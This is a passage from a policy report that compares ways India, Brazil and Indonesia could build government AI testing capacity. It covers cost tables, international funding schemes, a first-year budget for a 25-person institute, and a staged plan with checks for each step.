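The costs below assume $75,000 a year for each staff member, including taxes and benefits, and a 15% reserve for unexpected expenses. The times are guesses at how long a government would wait for its first useful result.

| Option | Requirements it mainly fills | First-year cost | Time to first result | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central institute of 25 | Staff, methods, computing power, a route to model access | $3.8 million | 12–18 months | It opens without testers, or nobody has to act on its findings |
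| Network of five university groups | Staff, methods, languages | $1 million | 6–9 months | Grants end, and nobody can take delivery of a secret model |
| Unit of six in a bank, cyber or data regulator | Legal power, a way to act, some staff | $0.75 million | 6–12 months | It sees one sector, or managers give its staff other work |
| Regional institute | Staff, methods, computing power | $0.4 million each for ten members | 2 years or more | Governments argue about the host, and each still needs its own powers |
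| Three people who read other institutes' results | Methods, at second hand | $0.25 million | Weeks | Nobody has tested the local language or product |
| Testing conditions in public purchasing | Access, a way to act | $0.15 million, plus a test for each contract | The next contract | Suppliers choose lenient testers, and private users get no protection |

A central institute could eventually meet most of the requirements in one place and give developers a single point of contact. Legislators would still have to decide its legal powers. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, wants rich countries to help set up institutes in poorer ones, beginning with a feasibility study within six months. India, Brazil and Indonesia would probably learn more from a small trial test, which would show in the same six months whether the government can hire testers and whether anybody wants their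 results.

Universities can start sooner, and they have found faults without any special access. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires examined a system for predicting teenage pregnancies in Argentina's Salta province. They reconstructed how it worked from its published method and found that its training data was contaminated. In Chile, the laboratory GobLab has worked with public bodies since 2021 to assess more than a dozen of their models, although it publishes only summaries.

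A network can also pool its members' knowledge of languages. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes the launch of one. Speakers there cited a model that translated a phrase meaning a pregnant woman's waters had broken as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that made this mistake could delay help for a woman in labour, and an engineer in California would be unlikely to think of testing for it.

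Outside testers can't always get access to a system, however. Amnesty International tried to audit one that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but could not get access and published its method instead. If an organisation with Amnesty's resources couldn't do it, a university group may not be able to either. The main reason to put some testers inside a regulator is that it may already have the power to demand access.

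A unit in a regulator is also cheap because it doesn't need its own lawyers, inspectors or building. India could put one in the Reserve Bank, Brazil in its Central Bank, and Indonesia in its cyber agency, BSSN. But a bank regulator's testers might find a fault that matters more to hospitals and not know whom to tell. A separate budget line would help stop managers from moving the testers to other duties.

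A shared regional institute appeals most to small countries. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. They note that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. India is large enough to pay for its own institute, and few of its neighbours share most of its languages. Indonesia has a better case for a shared body, because Singapore already has an institute and Malay is close enough to Indonesian for the two countries to share some of the task writing. Brazil could share Portuguese tasks with Portugal, Angola and Mozambique without a new institution.

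India might instead help other countries build capacity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposes a hub on India's public supercomputers that would give partner countries computing credits and train their government teams. This could be a cheap way for India to gain influence, but the hub would need experienced testers as teachers.

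Reading other institutes' results is by far the cheapest choice, and every country should do it. If Britain finds that a model can break into company networks, Brazil doesn't need to repeat the whole test. Three people could read each report and warn the right regulator, but they couldn't find out whether the same model is much less safe in Portuguese.

Purchasing conditions may be the most underused option. A government can write its demands into its next contract. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that even among the mostly rich members of the OECD, only 39% require a risk assessment before public bodies deploy AI. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants every sale of AI to her country to include the power to cut it off.

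A badly written condition achieves very little, though. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to get a yearly bias audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered had published one, and that those that did reported acceptable results. The law requires average figures, which can hide unfair treatment of a particular group. A better condition would name the failures that matter, let the buyer choose the tester, and require in advance that the results be published, whatever they are.

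Galdon Clavell and Magaard hope mainly that donors will make independent evaluation a condition of every grant and loan. They cite an encouraging precedent from medicine, where journal editors began in 2005 to accept only trials that researchers had registered in advance. Because researchers needed to publish, the editors had the power to enforce this rule, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years.

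Donors have less power over India and Brazil than over poorer countries. The paper estimates that donors spend $350–600 million a year on AI for development worldwide. Brazil's national AI plan alone averages about $840 million a year. In all three countries, the government probably pays for most public AI, so its finance ministry should impose the condition.

### International money and training

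The United Nations has proposed a Global Fund for AI, and its *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests starting with $1–3 billion. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres gave a target of $3 billion (UN News, 2026). He was still preparing recommendations for the fund in July (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). In late November the fund was still a proposal, and no government or company appears to have publicly pledged a sum. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will soon have to advocate for it.

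India, Brazil and Indonesia might not receive much money from the plan. It sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI expertise (tier 0) to those that develop leading models (tier 4), and the money would go first to tiers 0 and 1. All three countries have AI start-ups, capable universities and final or draft national AI plans, which seems to put them in tier 2 or 3.

The ideas for raising the money also look optimistic. One is for technology platforms to voluntarily give 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. The United Nations report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would take about 23 years to reach its target.

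Other schemes have more money behind them, but little of it is for testing.

| Scheme | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion sought | Proposed, with no known pledges |
| African AI fund | $60 billion | Announced in 2025 |
| Current AI, an international partnership | $400 million, with a target of $2.5 billion | Launched in 2025 |
| Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations | $500 million over five years | Pledged |
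| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $73.5 million for 144 organisations | Committed |
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | $200 million in grants, model credits and technical help | Announced in May 2026 |
| Eticas assessments with GIZ | Modest, no total published | Thirteen completed |

The United Nations report warns that several recent announcements of AI funds did not make clear where the money would come from. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that grants so far from Current AI, Humanity AI and the McGovern Foundation have funded work such as policy research, journalism and public education. None of the three makes independent evaluation a condition of its grants. The thirteen GIZ assessments are the smallest item in the table but the only one that has clearly produced tests of named AI systems.

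It is hard to say which kind of help works, and the United Nations report lists the lack of a shared understanding of this as a risk in itself. Even for the GIZ assessments, fixing the faults depends on each team's commitment and resources, according to the assessors' guide. Donors have counted the money and the projects, but apparently not how many faults were fixed.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a United Nations summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of graphics processors. The pools could help universities in very poor countries, but they would do little for India, which has plenty of cheap processors, or for a testing team in São Paulo, which could rent what it needs. Money for test-writers would be more useful to both.

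The Trusted AI Commons, which governments endorsed in New Delhi in February, is meant to share tools and benchmarks. The World Internet Conference also wants countries to share evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies. Public sharing suits software and scoring guides, but not test questions that countries still want to use. Brazil could put last year's fraud tasks in the Commons and exchange this year's privately with Portugal.

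At the same summit, AI companies made voluntary promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. These include stronger testing across languages and cultures and sharing aggregated data on how people use AI, but they set no pass mark. India could make them more useful by asking each company how many tasks it ran in Hindi and Tamil, on which version of its model, and how often the model failed. If a company refused to answer, that would show its promise meant little.

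China is another possible source of training. It was among more than twenty countries that had nominated centres for a United Nations network on AI capacity by July 2026, according to Global Issues. It also leads the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Brazil and Indonesia have signed up to. Those two countries could reasonably accept both Chinese and British training, since each would expose their staff to different models and methods. They should be more careful about letting China or Britain choose which models they test.

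Joint testing probably teaches more than a course, because a team has to produce results that other teams can compare with their own. The International Network's last joint test used 156 fraud tasks per language. If adapting and checking each task takes five hours, a set in Indonesian would take 780 hours, or about $16,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. Indonesia isn't a member of the network, but it could offer the finished tasks to Singapore's institute and ask to help run them.

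Groups such as AI Safety Asia also train officials. This can help a minister's adviser ask better questions, but a short course won't teach a lawyer to bring out a model's hidden abilities. A sensible way to check a course's effect is to give participants a flawed test report before and after it and count the faults they find.

### A first-year budget for 25 people

The budget below is for a central institute in any of the three countries. The pay and prices are assumptions, and the pay is meant to be high enough to attract some engineers who could work for a technology company.

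| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Senior engineers and test leaders | 6 × $120,000 | $720,000 |
| Other engineers | 8 × $70,000 | $560,000 |
| Specialists in hacking, finance and biology | 5 × $70,000 | $350,000 |
| Language and test-design staff | 3 × $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Security, legal and office staff | 3 × $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Outside speakers to write and check tasks | 8,800 tasks, as in the Indian example | $220,000 |
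| Rented computing power | 10 tests × 12,800 GPU-hours × $3 | $384,000 |
| Fees for using closed models | Estimate | $200,000 |
| Secure office and equipment | Estimate | $400,000 |
| One human uplift study | Estimate | $150,000 |
| Travel and training | Estimate | $100,000 |
| Reserve | 15% of the above | $499,000 |
| **Total** | | **$3.8 million** |

The pay scale is a much more important decision than the number of chips, since pay is about half the total cost and computing power about a tenth. Doubling the computing bill would raise the total to about $4.3 million, while doubling pay would raise it to about $6 million. Paying the ₹2 million (about $22,000) per person assumed earlier for Indian task-writers would lower the total to about $2.3 million, but few good engineers would join for that.

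Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the new safety institutes at $10 million, with a few dozen staff each, but don't show how they got the figure. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. Britain started with £100 million in 2023, and its institute can do work that a team of 25 could not, such as building large simulated networks for models to attack. The worked budget would pay for a serious small institute, but not for one like Britain's.

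The institute would still be a big increase on what these governments have set aside. It would cost almost nine times the $440,000 a year that India's programme for safe and trusted AI had in December 2024. It would use nearly all of the roughly $3.8 million a year that Brazil's plan allows for AI regulation and governance, and pay alone would use half. But the cost is small compared with the sums that donors discuss. Three such institutes would cost about $57 million over five years, less than 2% of the $3 billion that Guterres wants.

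The budget assumes that the staff stay. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate that 42% of the most talented AI researchers move abroad, because companies in richer countries offer better pay and equipment. If a quarter of the team left each year, 10 or 11 of the original 25 would remain after three years. If a tenth left each year, about 18 would.

A government can't match California's salaries, but it can offer early access to new models, permission to publish, and work that matters. It should still expect some people to leave, so at least two people should know how to run each test, and they should write down how they did it. A tester who moves to a local bank can still be useful, since the bank will need someone who can understand the institute's warnings.

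### An order of steps, with a check for each

A government could start with six people inside a regulator, for about $0.75 million, and commit the rest of the $3.8 million only if that team produces results. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria ties its payments to agreed results, and the United Nations report suggests doing the same for AI grants.

| When | Step | Check |
|---|---|---|
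| Months 1–3 | Choose a decision that a test could change, name the official who will take it, and hire six testers | The testers are on the payroll and the official has agreed in writing |
| By month 6 | Test one product and the model underneath it | A published report |
| By month 9 | Give the tasks to an outside team | A repeated result |
| By month 12 | Send the findings to the official | A changed decision |
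| Year 2 | Grow towards 25 people and ask developers for early access | A signed agreement and a test completed before launch |

The first check is meant to catch offices that have a website, a director and a launch event but nobody who can test a model. A donor should ask how many full-time testers the office employs and when they last ran a test. If the office still has no testers and has run no tests after a year, the donor should move its money from conferences to testers' salaries.

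A published report that finds nothing wrong still passes the second check, because otherwise the testers would have a reason to exaggerate.

For the repeat, a university or another country's institute should run the same tasks without help from the first team. With 400 tasks, the two scores should differ by less than about seven percentage points. A bigger gap probably means the teams used different settings or graded the answers differently. They should find out which before anyone acts on the result.

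If a foreign donor pays every salary, the institute may choose tests that interest the donor and close when the grant ends, so the government should pay the core staff from the second year at the latest. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that the partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation will leave health and education systems dependent on one company's model, tested against that company's own benchmarks. A testing team has to accept access to models from their developers, because nobody else can provide it, but it should not accept salaries from them or let them approve its reports.

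A changed decision is the hardest result to prove, because an official can always claim that a test was useful. The official should write down the planned decision before seeing the findings. Suppose Brazil's Central Bank plans to let a bank launch a chatbot in June. Testers then find that the chatbot reveals account details in 12 of 400 conversations, and the Central Bank delays the launch until the bank fixes the fault. The Central Bank's written decisions from before and after the test would show that the $0.75 million had paid for findings that delayed the launch.
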